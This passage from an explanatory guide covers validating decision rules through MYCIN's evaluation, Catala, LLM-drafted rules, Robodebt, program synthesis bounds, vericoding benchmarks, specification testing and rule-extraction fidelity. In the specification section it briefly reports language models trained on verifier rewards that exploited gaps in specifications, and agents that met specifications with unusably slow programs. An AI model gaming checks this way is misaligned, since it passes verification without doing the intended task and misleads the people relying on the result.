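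Eight specialists from outside Stanford, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not know that one prescriber was a program. For each case, they were asked to write down their own choice, then rate each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The eight specialists each rated ten prescribers on ten cases, for a total of 800 ratings. The table counts a prescription rated as equivalent or as an acceptable alternative as acceptable.

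| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
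| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The 65% score is the highest of the ten, though it would look mediocre without the other rows for comparison. The student's 30% suggests that the evaluators could distinguish better prescribing from worse. The earlier 75% had no comparable scores to judge it against.

However, the evaluators often disagreed. Any two of them agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time on average. They accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions, or 53.5%, and two people who accepted that share at random would agree about half the time. In one case, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin alone. The other four evaluators added a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable, so MYCIN's prescription did not get a majority. When the developers later scored the evaluators' own prescriptions against one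 another's judgements, the average was only about 70%. Even that may be too high, since evaluators could have read the ten prescriptions before writing down their own choice.

A score of 65% therefore means that MYCIN's prescriptions were about as acceptable as those of specialists, who often reject one another's choices in this field. It doesn't mean that 35% of its prescriptions were wrong. The study also doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than the faculty, because its lead over the highest-rated specialist was two ratings out of 80. Each case contributed eight ratings, so one different patient could have reversed the order. Yu and colleagues report a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group, but the student's low score must have contributed to it.

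Ten cases are also too few to establish safety. A program that misses a treatable cause in one case out of five would still have about an 11% chance of handling ten cases without a miss. Yu and colleagues call the small number of cases their main limitation and say that rating 100 prescriptions already took the evaluators a lot of time. They chose hard, varied cases because consecutive admissions might have been too alike, so the percentages can't be read as success rates on ordinary patients.

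MYCIN's developers decided against judging it by patient outcomes, because patients sometimes die despite the best available treatment and recover despite poor treatment. MYCIN might also sensibly recommend drugs for four likely bacteria when the real cause was a rare fifth that no expert would have suspected. The developers therefore counted the program as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong.

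The first lender can use most of this design. If its rules match the committee on 92% of the 200 old files, two committee members need to decide the same files separately before the lender can interpret that figure. If the two members agree with each other on 90% of the files, the rules are doing as well as can be expected, but if they agree on 99%, the lender needs to explain the 16 mismatches. Outside credit officers could then rate a mixture of decisions by the rules, experienced staff and a trainee, without knowing the source of each.

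### Turning a statute into code

Statutes leave less room for professional judgment than meningitis cases do, but tracing a program back to a statute is laborious. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) describe how French agencies turn statutes into programs. Government lawyers write a detailed specification in ordinary prose, and programmers turn it into code, often without consulting the statute. In interviews at one administration, staff said that the specification was often ambiguous and that programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. The lawyers also wrote the test cases, but tight budgets limited the number and quality of these tests.

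Catala is a programming language designed to shorten this chain. A lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together, putting the code for each paragraph directly beneath its text. Catala also follows the structure of statutes, which state a general rule first and exceptions later. Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, lets people who sell their main home leave the profit out of their taxable income. A later paragraph caps the amount at $250,000, another raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and a third cancels the benefit for anyone who used it on another sale in the previous two years. In Catala, each of these is written as an exception to the rule it modifies, in the same place as in the statute. If two definitions apply at once and neither has priority, the program reports an error and points to both, whereas in a decision table the order of the rows can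 determine the result without any warning.

The method is slow. Four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers covered about 15% of Section 121. It also depends on how carefully the lawyers read. Merigoux and colleagues showed part of the code to 18 law students with no programming experience, having secretly reversed one comparison so that "at most" became "at least". After a short introduction and a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. Only two of those seven had spotted the error, so the other five were prepared to vouch for code that was wrong. That should worry a validator, though the researchers' description of the result as very encouraging for a two-hour course is fair as a comment on readability.

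Merigoux and colleagues ran a larger trial on French family benefits, whose rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. They wrote the rules in Catala and found no differences when they compared the results on some test cases with those of the official online calculator. The calculator did not handle children in the care of social services, so they read its source code and found a fault in another part of it. The law lifts the income cap for one-child families in overseas territories, but the official code applied it anyway. The maintainers corrected the code after the researchers reported the fault.

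The comparison of outputs had missed this because no test case combined an overseas address, a single child and an income above the cap. Condition coverage of the official code would not have required such a case either, since the code contained no condition for it. The researchers could recognise the omission because they had already worked through the article that creates the exception. Close reading also uncovered errors at the Federal Highway Administration, where staff worked through PAMEX, a 327-rule system for planning road maintenance, with pen and paper and found programming errors that neither its developers nor its users knew about.

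Merigoux and colleagues also proved that the core steps of translating Catala into ordinary code preserve its meaning. The proof begins with the Catala text, so it doesn't rule out a misreading of the statute. *CUTECat* (2024) describes a testing tool for Catala programs and acknowledges that every translation of a legal text into code is an interpretation and may be wrong. The tool runs a program, records which conditions determined its path, and uses a solver to find inputs that lead to a different path. This automates the search for test cases, but a lawyer still has to supply the correct answers.

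### Rules drafted by language models

Many projects now have a language model write the first draft of the rules. Someone still has to compare the draft with the policy, without a human author to ask what the rules were meant to do.

*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) uses an unusually good reference, the official decision tables behind a Dutch government website where people find out whether they need a permit for, say, a wind turbine. The government publishes these tables along with the relevant legal articles. Graus gave GPT-5.1 the legal text for 95 of these decision models and asked it to write the tables. In the conditions where he ran the drafts, he also gave it the questions in the official model and the type of answer that model returns. For the 58 models with few enough combinations of inputs, he ran the drafts and the official tables on every combination,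 13,080 in all.

On average, the drafts gave the official answer in 51% to 53% of cases. A draft's resemblance to the official model was a poor guide to whether its answers were correct. One draft about wind-turbine noise had nearly the same structure as the official model but agreed with it in only 30% of cases. Another, about alarm systems, looked quite different because it left out steps that never affected the result, and it agreed in every case.

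Graus made five drafts of each model from different worked examples. For a third of the models, at least one draft matched the official version completely, and for half, at least one matched it in 90% of cases or more. He concludes that such drafts can save work as long as people check them. But choosing the best draft requires an official version for comparison, which an agency does not have when a law is new. The averages give equal weight to every combination of inputs, however rare, so they don't predict the share of real applicants who would get a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest language models, and newer ones may do better.

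When developers have no trusted version to compare a draft against, they check it in other ways. In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) have a language model split a policy into single rules and attach the exact passage behind each one. For Wikipedia's policy on neutral writing, this produced 119 rules. The software then checks that each quoted passage can be traced to the document, that every passage the model identified as an instruction has at least one rule, and that few rules share a name. All three scores were above 0.94. These checks make a reviewer's job much easier, but they don't measure whether a rule means the same as its passage. A rule that changed "at most" to "at least" would pass, as would a set of rules that omitted an instruction the model had failed to recognise.

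*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) checks whether the model's rules cover the whole legal passage, then checks each rule's form, meaning, preconditions and choice of names, and whether it correctly expresses an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. In the same study, a model could produce different rules from the same text even with the settings fixed to make its output repeatable. A lender should therefore store the exact draft it validates, and validate the rules again if it has the model regenerate them.

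Other projects have a model criticise and revise its own draft. In the system that *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes, the model does this until the quality stops changing, and ordinary software then applies the rules the same way each time. The paper says this process does not guarantee correct rules, and it omits the thresholds and scoring criteria, so outsiders can't judge how strict the process is. The model can also repeat the same misreading through every revision. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that its generated rules closely matched versions written by people, but warns that vague or context-dependent wording can still produce incomplete or incorrect rules. For the loan policy, the sensible precaution is to have a person write the test answers from the policy without seeing the draft. If the same model wrote both the rules and the answers, both could contain the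 same mistake, and the test would not reveal it.

### Robodebt and the missing legal basis

Robodebt began in 2015 as a scheme of Australia's Department of Human Services to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It relied heavily on "income averaging", which divides a person's income over a long period equally among the fortnights in that period. But the law requires employment income to be assessed fortnight by fortnight. A person might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, even those when she earned nothing, so she appears to have been overpaid.

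The Robodebt software did what its designers intended. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme described it as a system of business rules that could not depart from its defined actions. According to a summary of the commission's report, income averaging as the department used it did not produce accurate results or comply with the law. Victoria Legal Aid, which brought the court case that established the scheme was unlawful, says the government later agreed to repay more than $751 million and to pay $112 million in compensation to about 400,000 people.

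Checking the averaging rule against the statute would have exposed the problem, and officials in effect did this. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes a November 2014 email in which an official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, called the method flawed because it did not accord with the legislation. Two months later, a colleague wrote that using the data in this way would require a change in the law. But the Department of Human Services was building the scheme, and according to the legal magazine LSJ, the commission found no evidence that Social Services had passed on its 2014 legal advice at the time.

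Test cases would also have caught the averaging error if their expected answers had come from the statute. Peter Whiteford analysed data that the government gave the commission and found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income (ANU Reporter, *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*), so testers could easily have found a case that exposed the error. But if they had taken their expected answers from the scheme's own design, they would have averaged the income as well, and every test would have passed. Condition coverage would not have helped, because every condition could work exactly as written. A search for conflicts and gaps would have found nothing wrong with the averaging rule.

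Independent experts did judge the results. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals rejected income averaging in many cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out, yet the scheme stayed in place until 2019. Three of the five steps could therefore have revealed the fault, and two did, but the findings did not get to someone who would stop the rules from running.

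Several of the commission's recommendations aim to create that route. The commission says proposals for new policies should state whether they need a change in the law, and should include any legal advice on that point when they go to ministers. It says the welfare agency should identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal questions and bring them to senior officials. It also says outside experts should be able to examine the business rules where government automates decisions. A lender needs a similar route on a smaller scale, with a named person who receives the validator's findings and has the power to suspend a rule.

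### Keeping old cases when rules change

A tribunal decision is close to an ideal test case because it describes a real person's circumstances and includes an answer from someone with the authority to decide. A department that stored every decision and reran its rules on all of them would see the same failure repeatedly.

The MYCIN team found that new rules could interact with old ones in unexpected ways and spoil advice that had been good. *The Problem of Evaluation* recommends keeping a library of old cases and running all of them through each revised version of a system. Developers call this regression testing and use it mainly to protect rules that already work.

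In ripple-down rules, a method for maintaining expert systems that dates from the late 1980s, each rule keeps the case that prompted someone to write it, called its cornerstone case. When a rule gives a wrong answer, the expert adds an exception to it instead of editing it. The software lists the differences between the new case and the cornerstone case. The exception must use at least one of these differences as a condition, so adding it can't accidentally change the decision on the cornerstone case.

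Suppose the committee wrote Rule 1 after a bad loan to someone with a debt ratio of 0.52, an income of 30 and three years in the job. It now decides it should have approved the applicant with a ratio of 0.46, an income of 90 and twelve years in her job. The exception could require an income of at least 80, at least ten years in the job, or a ratio below 0.50. Any one of these conditions would approve her and still refuse the cornerstone case, but each would approve a different group of future applicants. The committee could run all three versions on the 200 old files to see how many past refusals each would overturn, and look at those files before choosing.

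Stored cases, like rules, need an authority to settle which answers are correct. If the committee changes its policy, some of the old answers become wrong, and someone has to correct them instead of adjusting the new rules until they pass. If the lender fills its library with the rules' decisions from last year, any mistakes in those decisions become the expected answers in the tests. The library also becomes less useful as evidence of accuracy each time a developer adjusts the rules to fit it. To find out how well the changed rules match the committee's judgement, the lender needs files that nobody consulted while changing the rules.

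## Validating rules produced by program synthesis

The second lender has no author to question about its rules. A synthesiser generated them to agree with past decisions or a formal specification, so checking them against the same material again will find no errors. The validator has to examine the material itself, because past decisions may be too few or too alike to exclude a wrong program, and a specification may not express what the lender wanted.

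*Automatic Programming* (Lyu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) calls synthesis from a specification "deductive" and synthesis from input-output pairs "inductive". The inductive kind is easier for people who can't program. FlashFill, for example, writes programs for spreadsheets such as Excel from very few examples. But many different programs usually fit the same few examples.

### Four decisions that fit two programs

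Suppose the lender's file contained only applicants A to D in the table below. The repaired four-rule set would reproduce all four decisions, but a single rule that approves applicants with a debt ratio below 0.45 and refuses all others would too.

| Applicant | Debt ratio | Income | Years in job | Past decision | Repaired rules | Single rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 60 | 3 | approve | approve | approve |
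| B | 0.20 | 30 | 8 | approve | approve | approve |
| C | 0.55 | 50 | 10 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| D | 0.50 | 25 | 1 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| E | 0.30 | 30 | 2 | none | refuse | approve |

A synthesiser that tries short programs first would return the single rule. The four decisions give no reason to prefer either program, but the programs give different results for applicant E, so a person has to decide what should happen to her. She falls into the gap in the original rules that the lender repaired by adding Rule 4. Unless the lender adds her to the examples, the next synthesis run could produce rules that approve her.

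Many other rule sets fit the file. With the three thresholds fixed, each of the four decisions determines the outcome in one of the eight regions and leaves four open, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 possible rule sets agree with the file. The answer for E excludes eight of them, and the lender would need three more answers, one for each region that is still empty, to leave only one. If the thresholds can vary, far more rule sets fit.

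Tools that repair software automatically have the same problem. Lyu and colleagues report that such a tool can find a bug fix that passes the supplied tests but fails others.

### How many examples are enough

A classical result from learning theory gives a number of examples that is enough to keep the lender's chance of getting a bad program to at most δ. A program is bad if it gives the wrong decision for more than a share ε of applicants. Let H be the finite set of programs that the synthesiser can return, and |H| its size.

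1. A bad program agrees with one randomly drawn decision with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. It agrees with n independent decisions with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
3. There are at most |H| bad programs, so the chance that any of them agrees with all n decisions is less than |H| × e^(−εn).
4. This is at most δ if

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a million candidate programs and ε = δ = 0.05, the numerator is 13.816 + 2.996 = 16.812, so 337 examples are enough. A billion candidates would need only 475, because the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the size of H. Halving ε doubles the number of examples. The ln|H| term is needed because the synthesiser picks its program after seeing the examples, and it disappears for a rule set that someone fixed beforehand.

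A file of past loans may not meet the conditions for this result. The examples have to be independent draws from the same population the rules will decide on. A file from before the lender accepted online applications doesn't meet this condition if those applications brought in different people. The developer also has to fix H before looking at the examples, and must count the wider set if they widen H after a failed run. Finally, the program has to agree with every example, which is impossible if two officers decided identical applications differently. A tool that tolerates a few mismatches needs a different formula.

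"Wrong" in this result means different from what the lender's staff would have decided. If the staff applied an unlawful criterion, 337 examples make it likely that the rules will apply it too.

The permitted errors can also fall entirely on one type of applicant. If 0.5% of applicants resemble E, a random file of 337 decisions has an 18% chance of containing none of them. The rules could get every such applicant wrong and still be well within the 5% limit.

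Many synthesisers can build programs of any length, so H is infinite and the formula is useless at the start. *SynGuar* (Wang, Baluta and colleagues, 2021) counts how many programs still fit after a few examples, then applies the formula to that smaller set. The examples the formula requires must be new, because the earlier ones determined which programs are in the set.

In the worked example, the task is to split a line of text after each of its first few words and put commas between the pieces. About 10⁴² programs fit the first example, 304,128 fit the first four and 18 fit the first twelve. For 18 candidates, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, the formula requires 137 more examples, or 149 in total. Applied after the first example, it would have required more than 2,000 more. In both of the first two examples, the first separator came after two characters, so the program synthesised from them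 just copied the first two characters of the line. The synthesiser was still overfitting after nine examples.

Wang and colleagues tested SynGuar on two sets of text-processing tasks, where it used 197 and 357 examples on average. With it, the synthesisers found the correct program in 14 of 16 tasks in one set and 53 of 59 in the other. Without it, they received either four random examples or the two to ten that came with the benchmark, and found the correct program in 0 of 16 and 36 of 59. The failures with SynGuar are consistent with its guarantee, which allows a program to be wrong on up to 5% of inputs.

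Wang and colleagues conclude that a synthesiser is unlikely to generalise from only two to four examples unless it has other information about the task. That seems right, but their remedy, which lets the synthesiser request correct answers whenever it needs them, would be more expensive for a lender because a credit officer would have to decide each new case.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

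When the reference is a formal specification, software can check a program on every possible input. Counterexample-guided synthesis uses this check to choose its examples. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the method as a loop between a learner and an oracle. The learner starts with no examples and proposes a program that fits the ones it has so far. The oracle either proves that the program meets the specification or returns a counterexample, which is an input on which the program fails, together with a correct output. The learner adds the counterexample to its examples and tries again, until it finds a correct program or runs out of time.

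The second lender could write a specification with three requirements:

- Requirement 1: refuse if the debt ratio is at least 0.45.
- Requirement 2: approve if the debt ratio is below 0.45 and income is at least 40.
- Requirement 3: approve if the debt ratio is below 0.45 and the applicant has at least 5 years in the job.

If the learner tries short programs first and moves the debt-ratio threshold in steps of 0.05, the loop might run like this:

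| Round | Proposed program | Counterexample (ratio, income, years) | Required decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve everyone | 0.50, 20, 1 | refuse |
| 2 | Refuse everyone | 0.30, 60, 3 | approve |
| 3 | Approve if income is at least 40 | 0.60, 60, 3 | refuse |
| 4 | Approve if the debt ratio is below 0.35 | 0.42, 60, 3 | approve |
| 5 | Approve if the debt ratio is below 0.45 | none exists | – |

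In round 5 the oracle proves that the program meets all three requirements for every possible applicant, although the learner saw only four examples. But the program is again the single rule, which approves applicant E. None of the requirements applies to someone with low debts, a low income and two years in the job, so the proof would succeed whether the program approved or refused her. With a fourth requirement to refuse such applicants, the oracle could have returned her as a counterexample in round 5.

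The proof shows that the program agrees with the specification, under the specification's assumptions, as *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out. It doesn't show that 0.45 is the right ceiling, that staff enter incomes in thousands, or that the lender's website runs the program the oracle checked. The loop can work with any reference exact enough for software to search for counterexamples, which sometimes includes a neural network.

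### Why a richer rule language can hurt

Padhi and colleagues found that letting a synthesiser use more kinds of condition, such as ratios or products of the recorded facts, can make its results worse. They ran five synthesis tools on 180 problems, each of which required a loop invariant, a statement about a program's variables that remains true every time a loop repeats. Each tool tried each problem with six grammars, or sets of permitted expressions. The simplest grammar allowed only tests of whether values were equal. The others added comparisons of size, then addition and subtraction, then multiplication by a constant, and so on up to general integer arithmetic.

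Some problems need a richer grammar, but with a richer grammar every tool also failed on some problems that it had solved with a simpler one. When the grammar allowed multiplication by a constant, the tool CVC4 failed to solve, within the 30-minute limit, 21 problems that it had solved with a simpler grammar.

A richer grammar can make a synthesis tool perform worse, both because the tool has more programs to search and because it may overfit. Padhi and colleagues compared pairs of successful runs of the tool LoopInvGen on the same problem with different grammars. Performance was worse with the richer grammar in 65% of the pairs. In 67% of these cases, the number of rounds stayed the same, which suggests a slower search. In 27%, the tool needed more rounds because it overfitted, proposing more programs that matched the examples but not the specification. One problem took 19 rounds and a third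 of a second with the second-simplest grammar, but 88 rounds and 68 seconds with the richest.

They also prove that no learner can avoid the difficulty altogether. For any learner and any number m, a rich enough grammar allows a problem that the learner can't solve from any m examples, however well chosen. When the number of possible inputs is finite, this follows from counting. A learner returns one program for each set of examples, and a rich enough grammar can express more functions than there are sets of m examples.

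One practical remedy is to run copies of a tool in parallel, each with a different grammar. This improved all five tools. Another is to alternate between grammars within a single run. With this change, LoopInvGen was on average five times as fast as the winner of the same category in a 2018 synthesis competition, and it solved two problems that no entrant had solved.

In these experiments, overfitting slowed synthesis but didn't lead to wrong answers, because the oracle rejected every program that failed the specification. A lender with only past decisions has no such oracle, so it could adopt a program that fits those decisions by chance. The lender should start with simple thresholds and allow more complicated conditions only if no program using simple thresholds fits. The validator also needs to know every grammar the developer tried, because the sample bound has to count the programs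 in all of them.

### Language models that write programs and proofs

In much recent work, a language model replaces the learner. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" for a task in which the model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. A proof checker then accepts the result or returns error messages, which the model can use in its next attempt.

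A benchmark from September 2025 contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and 10,868 of them passed quality checks. In Dafny and Verus, a solver fills in routine steps of a proof, while Lean usually needs the steps in more detail. Models had five attempts at most tasks and ten at one especially hard set.

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
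|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% |

The first column contains the headline results, but the second is more relevant to a lender using one model. The Lean figures leave out 4,006 tasks that Bursuc and colleagues reported separately because the tasks' specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. At least one model solved 42% of those.

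More recent results are much higher. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, retested 423 of the Lean tasks. In a set-up close to the original, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them, hardly more than GPT-5's 22.5%. It solved 95.0% when it could reason before answering, search a library of existing theorems and build on its earlier attempts, with up to 50 calls per task. The change of set-up therefore raised the score far more than the change of model. Yao chose three groups of tasks with high-quality specifications, so the 95% doesn't describe the whole benchmark.

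Large programs are still difficult to prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) contains 43 tasks built from real software projects, with 2,705 specifications in all. An agent, meaning a language model that can use tools and work through many steps, completed a task only if it proved every specification in it. The strongest agent completed 27 tasks, and ten were not completed by any agent tested. A rule set with four rules and three facts is much smaller, so the lender can expect to get its proof, though the proof's value depends on the specification.

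### How specifications go wrong

A specification can be incomplete, like the three requirements that left out applicant E. It can be mistaken, for instance because someone typed 0.54 instead of 0.45. It can be vacuous, so that any program satisfies it. For example, a requirement to approve applicants whose debt ratio is both below 0.45 and above 0.50 applies to nobody. It can also be impossible to satisfy.

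Such faults are common even in specifications that researchers publish as reference answers. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with human-written Lean specifications. Three agents based on different language models wrote their own specifications from the problem descriptions, then tried to prove them equivalent to the official ones. If an agent attributed a failed proof to a faulty specification, it had to explain the fault. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 official specifications. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all the findings.

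In 48 of the 80, the main error was in how the idea was expressed in Lean. The most common such error, in 15 problems, was writing "and" instead of "if … then". In the loan specification, "the debt ratio is at least 0.45 and the decision is refuse" would have to be true of every applicant, including those with no debts, so no program could satisfy it. In another 13, the official specification was sound, but the agents had interpreted the problem description differently, most often for inputs at the edge of the permitted range.

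Asking an agent to prove a program correct was a poor way to find these errors. For 34 of the flawed specifications, the strongest agent wrote a program and proved that it met the specification. This happened more often when the flaw weakened the specification. CLEVER's equivalence test could also fail. It counts two specifications as equivalent if the same programs satisfy both, so two specifications that no program satisfies count as equivalent. Sosso and colleagues found two equivalence proofs that succeeded for this reason.

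Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions from their benchmark. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications poorly translated from another language. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they may well be rarer among all tasks than among the solved ones.

Automatic search can make a weak specification more dangerous, because it may find programs that no human programmer would write. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained language models by rewarding them when Dafny accepted their work. The rate of accepted solutions rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit gaps in the specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks, further training raised the rate on the remaining ones from 9.7% to 31.1%.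 *P³* (2026) describes a milder version of the problem. When a specification doesn't limit running time, agents sometimes satisfy it with programs far too slow to use.

A model that writes both the specification and the program can make the same mistake in both, as it can when it writes both rules and their test answers. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) therefore scores models on 400 problems by checking whether a verifier accepts their programs and whether their specifications cover the stated requirements. Checking the specifications exposes failures that verification against the model's own specification can miss.

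### Testing a specification

A specification can be too strict, excluding correct programs, or too weak, admitting wrong ones, and it can be both in different places. These plain terms are safer than the technical ones, which papers define differently. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) calls a specification "complete" if it accepts every output that the informal description accepts. *VeriContest* (2026) calls much the same property "soundness" and uses "completeness" for the opposite one, that the specification captures all the requirements.

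A validator can check whether a specification is too strict by testing it on a program already known to be correct. *VeriContest* proves that programs accepted by an online judging system for programming contests meet their specifications. The lender could similarly test its specification on individual decisions that its credit manager has confirmed. If the specification forbids one of them, either the manager or the specification is wrong. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that the official program violated it. This uncovered several errors that human reviewers had missed.

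A validator can test whether a specification is too weak by deliberately adding errors to a correct program and checking whether the specification still accepts it. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) used these damaged programs, called mutants, to test short conditions that language models had written to check a program as it runs. One useless condition required the length of a list to be at least zero, which is true of every list. The conditions from one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 0.63 for holding when the program was correct, but only 0.26 for rejecting mutants.

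The repaired loan rules make this easy to try against the lender's three requirements:

| Change to the repaired rules | Do the changed rules meet all three requirements? |
|---|---|
| Rule 1 approves instead of refusing | No, they break requirement 1 |
| Rule 2 refuses instead of approving | No, they break requirement 2 |
| Rule 3 refuses instead of approving | No, they break requirement 3 |
| Rule 4 approves instead of refusing | Yes |
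| Rules 3 and 4 use 6 years instead of 5 | No, they break requirement 3 |
| Rules 3 and 4 use 4 years instead of 5 | Yes |

The specification misses two of the six mutants. Both treat some low-income applicants with under five years in the job differently from the repaired rules. Adding a requirement to refuse such applicants when their debts are low would catch both mutants.

After that addition, however, the specification determines the decision for every applicant and is as long as the rule set. Bursuc and colleagues note that formal specifications in existing benchmarks sometimes repeat the program. Proving that the two agree then shows little more than correct copying, and the lender should trace the requirements to its policy as if they were handwritten rules. A requirement that mentions no thresholds, such as "a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal", provides more independent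 evidence. It would catch a reversed income comparison in Rule 2 even if the detailed requirements contained the same mistake, though it would not reveal a wrong figure.

Automated tests find some faults but miss many. Sosso and colleagues report that an earlier study, which tested CLEVER's specifications on automatically generated inputs, flagged only 18 of the 161 problems. Language models asked to compare a specification with its description also miss errors. According to *AfterVibe* (2026), running test cases in the *Verus-SpecGym* experiments caught errors that a language model acting as judge had missed. Sosso and colleagues recommend using both tests and model comparison, and also having a model write a program from the specification, because the result can reveal a missing constraint.

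The lender can also have a solver look for two programs that both meet the specification but disagree about some applicant. With the original three requirements, the solver could return the repaired rules and the single rule, which disagree about applicant E. A credit manager who has never seen a formal specification can say whether E should get the loan.

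## Measuring how well extracted rules match the model

The third lender can settle applicant E's case without a credit manager, because it checks its rules against the network, which can give a decision on any applicant immediately. The lender can compare the two on as many applicants as it likes. It doesn't have to wait to see who repays, because fidelity depends only on the decisions made by the rules and the network. The hard parts are choosing the right applicants and not reading too much into one percentage.

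### Choosing the test applicants

The lender should set its test applicants aside before extraction starts. Extraction software chooses conditions that fit the cases it sees, so agreement on those cases is usually higher than on new ones. In *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) measured this difference by training networks on 25 public data sets and growing decision trees from the networks' predictions. They estimated each tree's fidelity from the training cases that ended up on each path. These estimates were on average six percentage points higher than the fidelity on new cases, and 19 points higher on one data set of sonar signals. When the researchers corrected the estimates with cases kept out of training, the average error fell to under one point.

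The test applicants should also resemble the people the rules will be used on. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) measures fidelity on real held-out examples, partly so that each type of case counts as often as it occurs. The artificial inputs that TREPAN generates are useful for growing a tree but less suitable for testing one. The 1995 version drew each feature separately, which can produce combinations that no real person has. A validation report should therefore include the source of its applicants, for example "a random tenth of online applications from January to June". If branch staff will apply the rules to people who walk in, the lender needs a second test on those people.

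The rules should also use only facts that will be available when someone applies them. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) extracted rules from a simple graph network, which classifies items using their own features and those of linked items. In three of their data sets, the items are scientific papers, the features are words and the links are citations. For each paper, they found a minimal set of words that determines the network's answer. They then trained a decision tree whose conditions test whether a given word is in that set.

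On Cora, a collection of papers, the method's 77 rules matched the network on 90.7% of test papers, while a rival method's 318 rules matched it on 78.6%. On Citeseer, another collection, 72 rules matched it on 83.5%. But checking any condition in these rules requires first running the network and working out what determined its answer. The equivalent for Rule 1 would be "refuse if the debt ratio helped to settle the network's decision". The third lender could use such a rule in its letters, because the network has already decided by then, but its branch staff could not use it. The fidelity figures may also overstate how well the rules predict the network's answers, because the rules' inputs already depend on those answers.

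Cavalcante and Rocha report 99.9% fidelity on a third collection, PubMed. The network's own accuracy on PubMed was also 99.9%, compared with 74.4% on Cora and 61.7% on Citeseer. This gap is odd enough that the PubMed results need checking before anyone relies on them.

### Four counts for 1,000 applicants

Suppose the third lender once approved 1,000 applicants without screening them, as an experiment, so it knows which of them repaid. It kept their records out of both training and extraction. It now runs the network and the four repaired rules on all of them and counts the correct decisions:

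| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rules right | 820 | 30 |
| Rules wrong | 40 | 110 |

The lender has only two possible decisions, so the rules and the network make the same decision whenever both are wrong. They agree on the 820 applicants they both get right and the 110 they both get wrong, which is 930 of 1,000, so fidelity is 93%. The network's accuracy is 86% and the rules' is 85%. If the lender had a third option, such as referring an applicant to a manager, two wrong decisions could differ, and only the matching decisions among the 110 would count toward fidelity.

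The accuracies are only one point apart, although the rules and the network disagree about 70 people, because most of the disagreements cancel out. Let b be the share of applicants on whom only the network is right, and c the share on whom only the rules are right. Then

network accuracy − rule accuracy = b − c

The size of b − c can't exceed b + c, and b + c can't exceed the share of applicants on whom the two disagree. Hence

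|rule accuracy − network accuracy| ≤ 1 − fidelity

If the network is 86% accurate and the rules have 93% fidelity, the rules' accuracy must lie between 79% and 93%. But rules with the same accuracy as the network don't necessarily have high fidelity, because they could disagree with it on 28% of applicants if the two never misclassified the same person.

The four counts also show that the network's one-point lead could easily be due to chance. If the rules and the network were equally accurate in general, each of the 70 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 would occur more than a quarter of the time. The lender can't conclude from this test that the network is better.

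### When most applicants get the same decision

The same 1,000 applicants look different when the lender counts decisions instead of correct answers:

| | Network refuses | Network approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules refuse | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Rules approve | 45 | 875 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The four rules still have a fidelity of 93%, but this is only three points higher than a single rule that approved everyone, which would agree with the network on 900 of the 1,000 applicants. The four rules reproduce 97% of the network's approvals and only 55% of its refusals. Only the second figure matters for the refusal letters. The rules would have approved 45 of the 100 people the network refused, so the lender has no rule to quote to those 45.

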